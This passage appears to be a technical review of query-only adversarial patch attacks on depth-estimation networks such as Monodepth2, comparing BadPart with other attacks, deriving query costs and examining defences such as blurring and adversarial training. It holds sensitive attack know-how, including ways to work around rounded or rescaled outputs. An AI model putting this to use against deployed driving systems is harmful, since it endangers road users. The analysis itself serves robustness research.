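Their settings don't resolve the question. The attack uses at most 10,000 squares, and the launch command in Cheng and colleagues' code repository gives nearly the same number. At 26 queries per step, a million queries would mean almost four steps per square on average. That seems high, since every step after the first requires a new record. A fair comparison with another attack should therefore count every image each attack sends to the model, instead of relying on the published totals.

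### Query-only and white-box results

Cheng and colleagues attacked Monodepth2, DepthHints, SQLDepth and PlaneDepth, four depth networks trained on KITTI. They built each patch from 100 scenes and scored it on 100 unseen ones. Each query attack ran until it stopped improving or reached a million queries. They pasted in all the patches digitally, so the results don't measure the effects of printing, lighting or viewing angle.

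The table gives the mean depth estimation error in metres for a patch covering 2% of the image. The last column is *BadPart*'s error divided by the white-box error.

| Network | GenAttack | HardBeat | Patch-RS | *BadPart* | White-box | Share of white-box error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.01 | 19.64 | 78.47 | 89.75 | 90.99 | 99% |
| DepthHints | 0.76 | 3.92 | 55.34 | 70.38 | 90.15 | 78% |
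| SQLDepth | 0.43 | 0.16 | 39.89 | 54.14 | 61.05 | 89% |
| PlaneDepth | 1.71 | 1.07 | 7.67 | 46.85 | 90.24 | 52% |

*BadPart* caused the largest error of the four query attacks on every network. Patch-RS, a random search, came second each time. GenAttack, the evolutionary attack, had almost no effect. Some of GenAttack's million-query values, including 0.76 and 0.43, appear with a minus sign in the 300,000-query results, so the signs may have been lost from the million-query results.

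The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of estimating gradients. The white-box attack used the same optimiser, patch size and position as *BadPart*, but it computes gradients for the whole patch, while *BadPart* updates one square at a time.

The near tie on Monodepth2 probably reflects that network's output ceiling. Cheng and colleagues also attacked three optical-flow networks, which estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames, and the white-box attack could cause much larger errors there. With a 2% patch, *BadPart* reached 34% of the white-box error on FlowNetC and only about 4% on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net. Optical flow is a different task, so these percentages don't measure the gap for depth, but they show that the same query attack can fall far behind when the output has more room to change.

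Larger patches didn't consistently increase the error. On PlaneDepth, *BadPart*'s error was 48.2 metres with a 1% patch, 46.9 with a 2% patch and 80.1 with a 3% patch. The white-box error fell from 90.2 metres with the 2% patch to 82.6 with the 3% patch. These errors are averages over the patch, so a larger patch can have a lower average even if it does more damage overall. Variation between runs may also have contributed, but the published results don't include a measure of it.

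### Why HardBeat lost to random search

HardBeat also estimates gradients, but did much worse than Patch-RS on all four networks. Tao, An and colleagues designed it for classifiers that return only a label (*Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, 2023). The attack adds random noises to a patch and counts how many images the classifier gets wrong with each one. Noises that increase the count point towards a better patch, and the others point away from it. The attack also returns to good patches from earlier in the search and tries points between them.

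The attack worked well on classifiers, with an average success rate of 74% against two commercial services. A depth model returns no labels, so Cheng and colleagues had to adapt the attack. If their version kept only the direction of each change in depth, it discarded the size, which is the extra information a depth map provides. On Monodepth2, HardBeat reached 19.64 metres within 300,000 queries and didn't improve over the next 700,000.

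### What each part of *BadPart* contributes

Cheng and colleagues also switched off three parts of *BadPart* and ran it for 300,000 queries. In the table, "normalisation" means dividing scores by the largest score in their group, "scaling" means dividing them by the group's size, and "error map" means using the map to choose squares. FlowNet2's errors are in pixels.

| Parts in use | Monodepth2 (m) | FlowNet2 (pixels) |
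|---|---|---|
| None | 38.41 | 6.90 |
| Normalisation | 41.96 | 8.75 |
| Scaling | 43.86 | 3.39 |
| Normalisation and scaling | 52.28 | 4.89 |
| Error map | 54.88 | 15.19 |
| All three | 60.46 | 17.13 |

The error map made the largest difference on both networks. Scaling helped on Monodepth2, but on FlowNet2 it weakened the attack whenever the error map was off, possibly because scaling gives large weights to trials with very small effects, as in the example with four scores.

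Patch-RS reached 57.72 metres on Monodepth2 with a 2% patch and the same number of queries. If the tests in the table also used a 2% patch, which seems likely, estimating gradients without these three additions was much less effective than random search, and even the complete attack was only slightly better. Liu is right that random search wastes information, but gradient estimation uses 20 queries to estimate each direction, and the patch may still get worse after the step.

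Cheng and colleagues chose 20 trials because this gave the best results for a given number of queries. With a single trial, the adjusted score is always +1 or −1, so the attack steps either along the noise or in the opposite direction. With 30, the estimate is better, but not by enough to justify the extra queries per step. They also tried allowing up to 15 steps without a new record before leaving a square, but leaving after the first such step worked best.

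### How secure is the lead over random search?

After 300,000 queries, *BadPart* was ahead of Patch-RS in 11 of the 12 depth comparisons, which covered four networks and three patch sizes. The exception was the 1% patch on Monodepth2, where Patch-RS reached 36.29 metres and *BadPart* 20.37. *BadPart* later overtook it and was well ahead after a million queries.

Cheng and colleagues describe *BadPart* as more query-efficient in general. For depth, their plots of error against queries cover only DepthHints and PlaneDepth, the two networks on which Patch-RS was weakest at 300,000 queries with a 2% patch. They don't discuss the result in which Patch-RS outperformed *BadPart*.

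The paper also gives three different errors for *BadPart* on Monodepth2 after 300,000 queries. The error is 60.46 metres in the test of the attack's components, 66.21 in the comparison with other attacks and 74.71 in the running-time results. The last two are for the same 2% patch. The attack involves many random choices, so the differences may come from separate runs, but the paper doesn't say so.

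All three figures are above the 57.72 metres for Patch-RS, but they span 14 metres, and the lead in the direct comparison is only 8.5 metres. *BadPart*'s advantage on Monodepth2 at this budget could therefore be partly luck. Its advantage is much clearer on the other networks. With a 2% patch, it reached 38.5 metres on DepthHints and 21.0 on PlaneDepth, compared with 5.7 and 1.0 for Patch-RS.

### What smaller budgets achieve

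Cheng and colleagues used *BadPart* to build universal patches and also ran it on a single image, which served for both training and validation. The table compares the universal and single-image versions on Monodepth2 with a 2% patch, with values in metres.

| Queries | Universal patch, unseen images | Patch for a single image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
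| 20,000 | 5.5 | 13.3 |
| 30,000 | 12.3 | 24.2 |
| 50,000 | 19.4 | 51.0 |
| 100,000 | 28.4 | 76.9 |
| 200,000 | 45.2 | not reported |
| 400,000 | 81.1 | not reported |
| 800,000 | 89.3 | not reported |

The universal patch hardly improved between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Most of the error it caused by then may come from the random stripes it started with, although the paper doesn't report their effect before optimisation. A test that stopped at 10,000 queries would have made Monodepth2 look fairly robust to this attack, even though the error later reached almost 90 metres.

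Attacking a single image took 100,000 queries to reach 76.9 metres, while the universal patch needed between 200,000 and 400,000. Part of the saving comes from validation, which requires one query per step instead of five. The larger part probably comes from each step improving the patch for the image it will be scored on, whereas a step towards a universal patch may help on one image and hurt on others.

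Two other attacks adapted from classification had very little effect on a single image, reaching only 1.6 and 2.2 metres after 100,000 queries. One of them searched over the position and transparency of a watermark, so it had few ways to change the pattern.

Monodepth2 was the easiest of the four depth networks to attack. After 50,000 queries, the depth error on DepthHints was only 6.8 metres, about a third of the error on Monodepth2. DepthHints was even harder to attack when the patch had to work anywhere in the image. Cheng and colleagues averaged gradients estimated at three random positions for each step and tested the patch at 100 positions. After a million queries, the error was 46.6 metres, compared with 70.4 metres for a patch fixed at the centre.

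The attacker doesn't need the model's own training data. On Monodepth2, a patch built from nuScenes images reached 78.4 metres after 300,000 queries, compared with 66.2 metres for one built from KITTI images. There is no obvious reason why images from another dataset should work better, so the difference again suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Patches built from KITTI also worked on 20 nuScenes images, with errors close to those on KITTI.

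How long an attack takes depends on where the model runs. On a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, 300,000 queries took about half an hour for Monodepth2 and DepthHints and four hours for SQLDepth and PlaneDepth. Cheng and colleagues note that 50,000 queries would take 14 hours on a service limited to one query per second. At that rate, a million would take more than 11 days. Commercial services may also charge for queries. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that one commercial image classifier cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so a million-query attack would cost at least $2,400.

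### The test on Google's portrait model

Cheng and colleagues also attacked Google's portrait depth model, this time trying to make the patched area appear closer. They used ten portraits of 256 × 192 pixels and a 31 × 31 patch, about 2% of the image. After 50,000 queries, the mean predicted depth of the patched area had fallen from 0.431 to 0.243, a reduction they report as 43.5%. They don't describe a separate test set, so it is unclear how well the patch works on new faces.

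They give these depths in centimetres, which can't be right, since it would put the face less than half a centimetre from the camera. TensorFlow's example code sets the minimum and maximum output depth to 0 and 1, so the reported values are probably positions on that scale, not physical distances. If so, the attack moved the prediction by 0.188, or about 19% of the output range. The 43.5% would equal the relative change in distance only if 0 on the scale meant zero distance from the camera.

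Cheng and colleagues' repository supports the view that this model isn't an online service. In its instructions, the user starts a server on their own computer, runs the depth model there and sends it the attack's queries. This would explain how the team could send 50,000 queries in under four hours without hitting a rate limit.

The experiment still fairly tests *BadPart* on a model that the attack's designers didn't train, using only the returned depth maps. It doesn't show that a remote service would accept so many similar images. The repository also uses different settings for this model, including a larger starting square, so the attack may need some tuning for each new target.

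### Later attacks and newer models

Research since *BadPart* has mostly moved to other tasks. The closest successor is PatchHunter, the attack on stereo depth networks in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*. It describes a patch by nine visual attributes, including shape, texture, repetition and blur, instead of adjusting pixels. These attributes give about 44,000 possible patterns, and reinforcement learning selects which ones to try based on the results of earlier queries.

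In tests on unseen KITTI images, PatchHunter's patterns matched or beat the best white-box patches that the same study optimised pixel by pixel, so a well-chosen set of patterns can be more useful than exact gradients. This result may not carry over to monocular depth estimation, because the successful patterns contained many repeated blocks. Such blocks can confuse a network that has to match points between two views, which a monocular network doesn't do.

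*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still uses NES to update a patch, while another part of the attack chooses where to put the patch and when to enlarge it. The attack suppressed an object detector's original top category in 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries, fewer than *BadPart* needs for two steps. But this is much easier than making a universal patch that changes depth by tens of metres, because each patch had to suppress only one category in one image and covered 8.3% of that image on average.

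Query-only attacks have been less successful against image compression networks, which also return a value for every pixel. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) tested NES and Square Attack on these networks with 10,000 queries per image and found both inefficient. That budget may have been too small, since *BadPart*'s universal patch had also achieved very little after that many queries.

As of December 2026, no published work seems to have tested a gradient-estimating query attack on a transformer depth model such as Depth Anything. The nearest evidence is Kusakabe and colleagues' projected-light attack on Depth Anything V2, but it used evolutionary search, so it doesn't show whether estimating gradients would take fewer queries.

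A tester could measure how much the missing gradients matter on a current model by running *BadPart*, Patch-RS and a white-box attack with the same small patch. This would take fairly little effort because the model's weights are public. *BadPart* might need some changes first. Cheng and colleagues chose to update squares partly because convolutional filters are square, but changes that line up with the patches into which a transformer divides the image may work better against it.

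## Why attacks without gradients are harder

Attacks are harder without the target's gradients for several reasons, and the evidence for them varies. The table lists these reasons roughly in order of importance.

| Obstacle | Setting it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system returns no depth map | Query-only access | Follows from the definition of a query |
| Each query measures only one slope, and there are many values to adjust | Query-only access | Derived, and consistent with experiments |
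| The substitute's gradients differ from the target's | Substitute model | Loss of strength measured on depth models, cause only plausible |
| One patch has to work on many images | All settings, but query-only access most | Measured on depth models |
| Rate limits and fees | Query-only access | Arithmetic, once the limit is known |
| The system rounds or rescales its depth maps | Query-only access | Derived, but not tested on depth models |
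| There is no example of a target class to start from | Query-only access | Plausible, and probably minor |

### One slope per query

Let $J$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the mean predicted depth of a car, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the $d$ values the attacker can adjust. A backward pass computes $g$ by working back from $J$ through the network. It computes each layer's derivatives once and reuses them for every input value, so its running time hardly depends on $d$. When Wong and colleagues attacked Monodepth2, 500 steps took about 12 seconds, or 24 milliseconds per step, while a forward pass alone took 22 milliseconds.

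Without gradients, the most direct method is finite differences. The attacker changes one value by a small amount $\sigma$ and records the effect:

$$\hat g_k=\frac{J(x+\sigma e_k)-J(x)}{\sigma},$$

where $e_k$ is 1 for value $k$ and 0 for all the others. A full gradient takes $d+1$ queries, one for each value and one for the unchanged image. For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, put the cost at 268,204 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, moved each value both up and down. This is more accurate, because the error shrinks with the square of the step size, but it would raise the cost of one full gradient to 536,406 queries.

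Wong and colleagues attacked images of 640 × 192 pixels. Replacing their gradients with finite differences for all 500 steps would take

$$(640\times192\times3+1)\times500=184{,}320{,}500\ \text{queries}.$$

At 22 milliseconds per query, the attack without gradients would take 47 days instead of 12 seconds. On a service that accepts one query per second, it would take nearly six years. Processing images in batches would shorten the 47 days but wouldn't reduce the number of queries.

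### What a few random trials can recover

Query attacks on depth models, such as *BadPart*, try a few random patterns to get a rough estimate of the gradient. For a small step of fixed length along this estimate, the rise in $J$ is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, so this cosine is a natural measure of the estimate's quality.

The cosine depends on the number of trials $q$ and the number of values $d$. Take any $d$ directions at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between $g$ and these directions add up to 1. If the directions are random, none is favoured, so each squared cosine is $1/d$ on average. Now suppose the attacker measures the slope along only $q$ of them, $u_1,\dots,u_q$, each of length 1. The estimate

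$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{q}(u_i\cdot g)\,u_i$$

is the part of $g$ that lies in those $q$ directions, and its squared length is on average $q/d$ of the squared length of $g$. The cosine between a vector and its own projection is the ratio of their lengths, which gives

$$\cos(\hat g,g)=\frac{\|\hat g\|}{\|g\|}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}.$$

Independent random patterns overlap slightly, which makes the estimate a little worse. For directions drawn uniformly at random, a theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives a squared cosine of $q/(d+q-1)$, which is almost the same as $q/d$ when $q$ is much smaller than $d$. The table applies the theorem's formula to the 20 trials that *BadPart* uses for each estimate.

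| Values to adjust | Example | Cosine with 20 trials | Trials for a cosine of 0.5 | Queries for finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | One of *BadPart*'s last squares | 0.77 | 5 | 16 |
| 480 | One of its first squares | 0.20 | 160 | 481 |
| 19,200 | A whole 80 × 80 patch | 0.03 | 6,400 | 19,201 |
| 368,640 | A 640 × 192 image | 0.007 | 122,880 | 368,641 |

Switching to finite differences late in the attack might save queries. For the last squares, this method would need fewer queries than 20 random trials and would give a nearly exact gradient.

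The improvement from 0.03 to 0.20 makes small squares look better than they are. A step on one square leaves the rest of the patch unchanged. If the slopes are spread evenly over the patch, a square of 480 values contains only $\sqrt{480/19{,}200}$ of the gradient's length, or about 0.16. The cosine between the step and the gradient of the whole patch is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{480}}\times\sqrt{\frac{480}{19{,}200}}=\sqrt{\frac{20}{19{,}200}}\approx0.03,$$

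the same as if the attacker had varied the whole patch at once. Small squares therefore have to help in some other way, for instance by letting the attacker concentrate on the places with the steepest slopes. This fits the component tests by Cheng and colleagues, in which the error map that chooses the squares made the largest difference.

#### Why extra steps don't remove the cost

An attacker could accept poor estimates and simply take more steps, but in general this doesn't save queries either. Suppose a step of length $s$ has cosine $c$ with the gradient, and $J$ curves downwards with strength $L$. The gain is

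$$c\,\|g\|\,s-\tfrac12Ls^2,$$

which is largest at $s=c\|g\|/L$, where it equals $c^2\|g\|^2/(2L)$. A step along the true gradient has $c=1$, so a step based on $q$ trials gains only about $q/d$ as much. Matching one white-box step takes about $d/q$ such steps, with $q$ queries each, for a total of about $d$ queries. This is roughly the cost of finite differences again.

Nesterov and Spokoiny's 2017 paper *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* is the standard rigorous treatment, and it also finds a slowdown proportional to the number of values. A depth network's error isn't convex, so their guarantee doesn't apply directly, but the rule gives a sensible order of magnitude. *BadPart*'s limit of one million queries allows about 52 queries for each value in an 80 × 80 patch, roughly enough to compute 52 full gradients by finite differences.

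Without prior knowledge of the gradient, an attacker can't gain much from a better formula for combining the results of random trials. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that the usual estimate is almost equivalent to least squares, which is optimal when the attacker has no such knowledge.

### How good the gradient has to be

Classifier experiments show that an attack can succeed with a very rough gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry took a single gradient-sign step with a budget of 0.05, using the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the input values and random signs for the rest. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the images.

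Cheng, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 by estimating the gradient from 50 random directions per step. By their theorem, this estimate has a cosine of only about 0.014 with the true gradient. The attack still succeeded on 97.7% of 1,000 images, and successful attacks took an average of 1,309 queries, or about 26 steps.

These results probably overstate how well rough gradients work on depth models. An untargeted attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label changes, which may take only a small change to the image, but a patch meant to add tens of metres to the predicted depth has to keep improving long after it first shifts the prediction.

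Attackers can also exploit regularities in the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so most of what an attacker learns at one step remains useful at the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients. Using both regularities cut the attack's failure rate on Inception-v3 from 22.2% to 4.6%, and the average number of queries in successful attacks from 1,735 to 1,117.

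Cheng, Dong and colleagues instead took their prior knowledge from a substitute model, choosing random directions that lean towards the substitute's gradient. This reduced the average from 1,309 queries to 745 on Inception-v3 and from 673 to 265 on another classifier, ResNet-50, without lowering the success rate. If $\alpha$ is the cosine between the substitute's gradient and the target's, their analysis implies that the attacker should use the substitute's gradient alone, and spend no queries on random directions, whenever

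$$\alpha^2\ge\frac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}.$$

For 20 trials on a whole 80 × 80 patch, the threshold is a cosine of only 0.045. For a square of 480 values, it is 0.27. A substitute can therefore be more useful than 20 queries even if it is far too inaccurate for an ordinary transfer attack. The attacker can estimate $\alpha$ with about a dozen queries instead of guessing it, and Cheng, Dong and colleagues repeated the part that needs more queries only every ten steps.

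*BadPart* doesn't use a substitute model, so adding one might reduce the number of queries it needs. Whether this would work for depth estimation is unknown. Wong and colleagues found that whole perturbations didn't transfer between their networks, but the networks' gradients could still have had a small positive cosine similarity.

### Image resolution

Cheng and colleagues name high resolution as a main reason earlier black-box patch attacks did poorly on depth models. Most of those attacks used images of 32 × 32 pixels or less, while a KITTI image is 1242 × 375. A patch covering 1% of the image has about 10 pixels at 32 × 32 and about 4,660 at KITTI's resolution.

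They add that the search space grows exponentially with resolution. The number of possible patches does grow that fast, but an attacker who estimates gradients doesn't search through all of them. The number of trials needed for a given cosine grows only in proportion to the number of values, so the KITTI patch needs about 455 times as many.

The depth attacks probably needed so many more queries than attacks on ImageNet classifiers because their goal was harder. A universal patch has to cause a large error on images the attacker hasn't seen. Resolution can't explain the difference, since a 640 × 192 depth input has only 37% more values than an Inception-v3 input, and *BadPart*'s patch has far fewer than either.

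An attacker can avoid many of the extra queries that high resolution requires by not adjusting every pixel separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues optimised a 32 × 32 noise image and enlarged it to the classifier's 299 × 299 input, which reduced the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072. Dividing an 80 × 80 patch into tiles of 4 × 4 pixels would leave 1,200 values, and a gradient estimate from 20 trials would then have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the true gradient for the tiles. How strong the attack would remain depends on whether the depth model responds to coarse patterns.

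### One patch for many images

A universal patch has to raise the average error over many images, but each of *BadPart*'s gradient estimates comes from a single image. Let $g_x$ be the gradient for image $x$ and $\bar g$ the average over all images. The errors in the estimate are random and point no more towards $\bar g$ than away from it, so the two cosines roughly multiply:

$$\cos(\hat g,\bar g)\approx\cos(\hat g,g_x)\times\cos(g_x,\bar g).$$

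Suppose one image's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the average gradient over the whole set. An estimate that has a cosine of 0.20 with that image's gradient then has a cosine of only 0.10 with the average. By the curvature argument above, the attacker needs about four times as many steps. The 0.5 is illustrative, because Cheng and colleagues don't report how similar the gradients are across images.

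White-box attacks also get weaker when one pattern has to work across many images, as Zhang and colleagues found with their universal perturbations. But a white-box attacker needs only 100 backward passes to average over 100 images. With 20 trials and one query for the unchanged patch on each image, a black-box attacker needs 2,100 queries to estimate the same average.

This helps explain why *BadPart*'s universal patch improved much more slowly than its single-image patch. The extra validation queries explain little of the gap, because they change the number of steps by at most 18%.

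### Starting without a class example

Some attacks on classifiers start from an image of the target category, the one the attacker wants the model to predict. When the classifier returned scores for only its top categories, Ilyas and colleagues started from such an image and gradually blended in the original picture, keeping the target among the top categories throughout. Cheng and colleagues argue that attacks on depth models can't start this way because depth models have no categories.

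This argument is weaker than the others. Ilyas and colleagues needed the example because the target category's score would otherwise have been hidden from the attacker, whereas a depth map always includes a value for the attacked region. Depth attackers may also have an equivalent starting point. To make a model predict an empty road, they could start with a photograph of an empty road and blend in the real scene while keeping the predicted depth map nearly the same. Whether this would save queries is an open question.

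### Gradients from a different network

An attacker with a substitute model can compute gradients on it without querying the target, so the number of values hardly matters. The difficulty is that the attack weakens when transferred to the target, which researchers usually attribute to overfitting to the substitute.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this explanation from a classifier. They tracked the cosine similarity between the substitute's gradient and the target's during an attack and found that the substitute was useful at first but became less so as the attack went on. That would explain why repeated steps help a direct attack a lot but add little after transfer. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for two depth networks, although a tester with the weights of both would need only one extra backward pass per step.

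### Query limits and altered outputs

Rate limits and fees restrict how many queries an attacker can make, which limits how accurately the attacker can estimate the gradient. Cheng and colleagues consider the number of queries needed for a universal patch acceptable because the attacker makes them only once. A single-image attack needs new queries for every image.

A service may also round its depth maps. Suppose it stores each depth as a whole number from 0 to 255, covering 0 to 100 metres. The steps are then 0.39 metres apart, and a single pixel often won't register a smaller change. The average over a patch usually will, because a small shift pushes some of the pixels over to the next step. If the rounding errors of an 80 × 80 patch are independent, the typical error in its mean depth is

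$$\frac{0.39}{\sqrt{12}\times\sqrt{6400}}\approx0.0014\ \text{metres}.$$

Rounding is a bigger problem if the model predicts the same depth for the whole patch. All the pixels then round the same way, and a change of up to 0.39 metres can go unnoticed.

Rounding affects finite differences more than it affects random patterns. Changing all 480 values of a square by $\epsilon$ typically changes $J$ by about $\epsilon\|g\|$, while changing only one value by $\epsilon$ typically changes $J$ by about $1/\sqrt{480}$, or 1/22, as much.

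Rescaling can hide progress completely. If the service stretches every depth map so that its farthest point is always 1, a patch that has become the farthest point stays at 1 however much farther away it moves. The attacker can get around this by choosing two reference points that the patch doesn't affect. Let $v_p$ be the returned value for the patch and $v_1$ and $v_2$ those for the reference points. If the service has applied an unknown scale and shift to the depths $D$, then

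$$\frac{v_p-v_1}{v_2-v_1}=\frac{D_p-D_1}{D_2-D_1}.$$

The scale and shift cancel, so the ratio still rises as the patch moves farther away. This requires only that the two reference points have different depths and that the patch's influence stays fairly local.

Ilyas and colleagues found that attacking a classifier takes more queries when its outputs are less detailed. The median targeted attack took 11,550 queries when the classifier returned all its scores, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. No comparable figures seem to exist for depth models.

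### When there is no depth map

Someone watching a car from outside can see whether it brakes but not what distance it predicted, which is closer to seeing a label than a depth map. Ilyas and colleagues made up for missing scores in their label-only attack by adding random noise to each candidate image many times and averaging the rank of the target label. On a road, each noisy copy would require another physical trial, so millions of queries would be infeasible.

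Even an attacker who has extracted the depth maps from a car would have to print and film each version of a patch. Cheng and colleagues describe query attacks with physical patches as an unsolved problem. Kusakabe and colleagues avoided printing by using a projector, but their scene had to stay still for thousands of trials. It is more practical to run the search on another model, as He and colleagues do for lens scratches, although the attack is then less effective on the target model.

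### What works in the attacker's favour

Depth maps are much easier to attack than labels because their values change continuously. Daimo and colleagues point out that a search can use the depth map directly, without confidence scores. If two candidate attacks both fail to hide a car, the attacker can still rank them by how far each one shifts the car's predicted depth, while a label-only classifier would give the same answer for both. Visible progress can still be slow, as it was during the first 10,000 queries of *BadPart*'s universal attack.

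Existing attacks also leave much of the depth map unused. *BadPart* uses the full map to choose squares, but it reduces each trial to a single number, the change in mean depth. An attacker could instead vary all 40 squares of an 80 × 80 patch at once and score each square by the change in depth at its own location. If each square affected only the depth at that location, 20 queries would give 20 trials for every square, and the cosine for the whole patch would rise from 0.03 to 0.20. Reaching 0.20 from mean depth alone would take 800 trials. Real depth networks use context from a wider area, so effects from neighbouring squares would add noise and reduce the gain. The idea is still promising to test because it uses information that classifiers don't return.

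An attack also needs far fewer queries when it has few parameters. With four values, finite differences would need five queries per gradient, and He and colleagues' scratch search needed only 100 evaluations without estimating gradients. But a small search space may not contain a successful attack. In one example from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a targeted attack on a picture of a bagel failed with 32 × 32 noise. They dealt with such cases by starting with a coarse pattern, enlarging it when progress stalled, and using the coarse result to decide which pixels to adjust first.

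## Testing a defended model under both kinds of access

A defence can make a depth model robust by making it less sensitive to changes in the image. It can also leave the model just as sensitive and only spoil the gradients an attacker would use to find a harmful change. Researchers call this gradient masking. White-box attacks fail in both cases, so a tester who runs only those can't tell masking from robustness. An attack that doesn't use the defended model's gradients may still succeed, which would expose the masking.

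### How a defence can spoil the gradients

In the simplest example, a defence $T$ rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network $f$. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient of the loss through $T$ is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Larger changes can still move values to the next level, and the network responds to those changes as it did without the defence.

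The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such gradients shattered, its term for gradients that are missing or wrong because the defence isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. It also describes randomised defences, which make the gradient differ from one pass to the next, and defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next pass. Repeated passes can make the gradient vanish or explode, because the chain rule multiplies in another factor for each pass.

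Masking was common among early defences for image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. They also developed ways around all three kinds of spoiled gradient.

### When the weaker attacker wins

Let $E^*(\epsilon)$ be the largest error that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Attacks don't measure this value directly. Each one finds some perturbation, so its error is a lower bound:

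$$E^*(\epsilon)\ge\max\big(E_{\text{white-box}},\,E_{\text{transfer}},\,E_{\text{query}}\big).$$

An attacker with the weights can also run transfer and query-only attacks, so full access should never produce a smaller error than black-box access. If a query-only attack does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradient attack has missed stronger perturbations. This doesn't seem to happen on undefended depth networks. Cheng and colleagues compared *BadPart* with a white-box attack on four networks and three patch sizes, and the white-box attack caused the larger error in all 12 cases.

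*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats a black-box attack succeeding where a white-box attack fails as a strong sign of gradient masking. If the white-box attack fails and the black-box attack only partly succeeds, the defence probably combines masking with some real robustness.

A badly tuned white-box attack can produce the same pattern, so the tester has to rule that out first. The absence of the pattern is only weak evidence against masking, since query-only attacks can fall far short of white-box ones even without a defence. On PlaneDepth, *BadPart* reached only about half the white-box error with the two smaller patch sizes. If a defence masks the gradients of a network like that, both attacks might fail while the network remains vulnerable. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that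 add random noise to a network and concluded that a popular checklist of five signs of masking misses some cases, so it can't be conclusive.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker optimises against the defended model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

An oblivious attack leaves $T$ out of the optimisation, and the tester applies the defence only afterwards. This can overstate how well the defence works. As a baseline, Belousov and colleagues computed PGD perturbations for a DINOv2 depth model, then flipped the attacked images horizontally before giving them to the model. The flip reduced the error on attacked images from 6.41 to 2.12 metres and raised the error on clean images only from 0.55 to 0.56 metres. But an attacker who knew about the flip could compute the perturbation on the flipped image and flip it back, and the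 model would be about as vulnerable as before.

If the defence is randomised, an adaptive attack averages the gradient over many random draws, as patch attacks do over viewing angles and lighting. If the defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can use a straight-through estimator, which applies the rounding on the forward pass but treats its derivative as 1 on the backward pass. If the defence changes the network's weights, the attacker has to recompute the perturbation on the new weights.

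A query-only attack is adaptive without extra work, as long as its queries pass through the defence. It measures how the complete system responds, even if that system isn't differentiable. A transfer attack also avoids masked gradients but usually isn't adaptive, because the attacker optimises it on a model without the defence.

### Blurring and retraining

Wong and colleagues tested two defences for Monodepth2 against their attack that rescales the whole scene. The first was to blur the attacked image. When the attack tried to make the scene appear 10% closer or farther away with the largest budget, 0.02, the prediction still came within about 3% of the target, compared with less than 0.5% without blurring. Against the undefended network, the attack came equally close with a budget of 0.002, so an attacker could offset the blur by using ten times the budget.

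This attack was oblivious, but an adaptive version would be easy to build. Blurring is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can get the gradient through a symmetric blur by computing the ordinary gradient at the blurred image and blurring the result. The defence therefore doesn't mask the gradient, though it does offer some protection by removing fine detail from the perturbation. Wong and colleagues don't report how much blurring harms predictions on clean images.

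Their other defence was adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. They computed perturbations for about 22,600 training scenes and trained Monodepth2 for 40 epochs to minimise

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(x+v)\|_1}{f(x)},$$

the relative difference between its predictions with and without the perturbation $v$. Afterwards, the attack missed the 10% targets by about 7% at the smallest budget and 5% at the largest. Without any attack the miss would be 9% to 11%, so the attacker still achieved about half of the intended change at the largest budget. Adversarial training and blurring were about equally effective at the smallest budget, and adversarial training was better at the largest.

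Wong and colleagues don't specify whether they recomputed the perturbations on the retrained network, so the test may not have been adaptive. They also don't report accuracy on unperturbed images, which matters because the loss measures only how consistent the two predictions are. If both predictions come from the network being trained, a network that returned the same depth map for every image would have a loss of zero.

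### Training against patches

*Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) avoids that problem by using a second view of the scene to check the network's depth predictions. Zhiyuan Cheng led this work and later *BadPart*. The training code pastes a picture of an object into a scene as if it were a flat board, adds an adversarial pattern, and synthesises the views from two camera positions. The network predicts depth from one view, and the code uses that depth to reconstruct the view from the other. A wrong depth gives a poor reconstruction, so the reconstruction error can train the network to predict the right depth without any measured values.

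During training, the method limits how many pixels the pattern may change but not how much each one changes. This resembles a real patch more closely than small changes across the whole image do. An extended version, *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), reports that an attack covering a tenth of an object caused a mean error of 6.08 metres on the original network and 0.25 metres on the hardened one. Adversarial training with depth labels reduced the error only to 1.18 metres.

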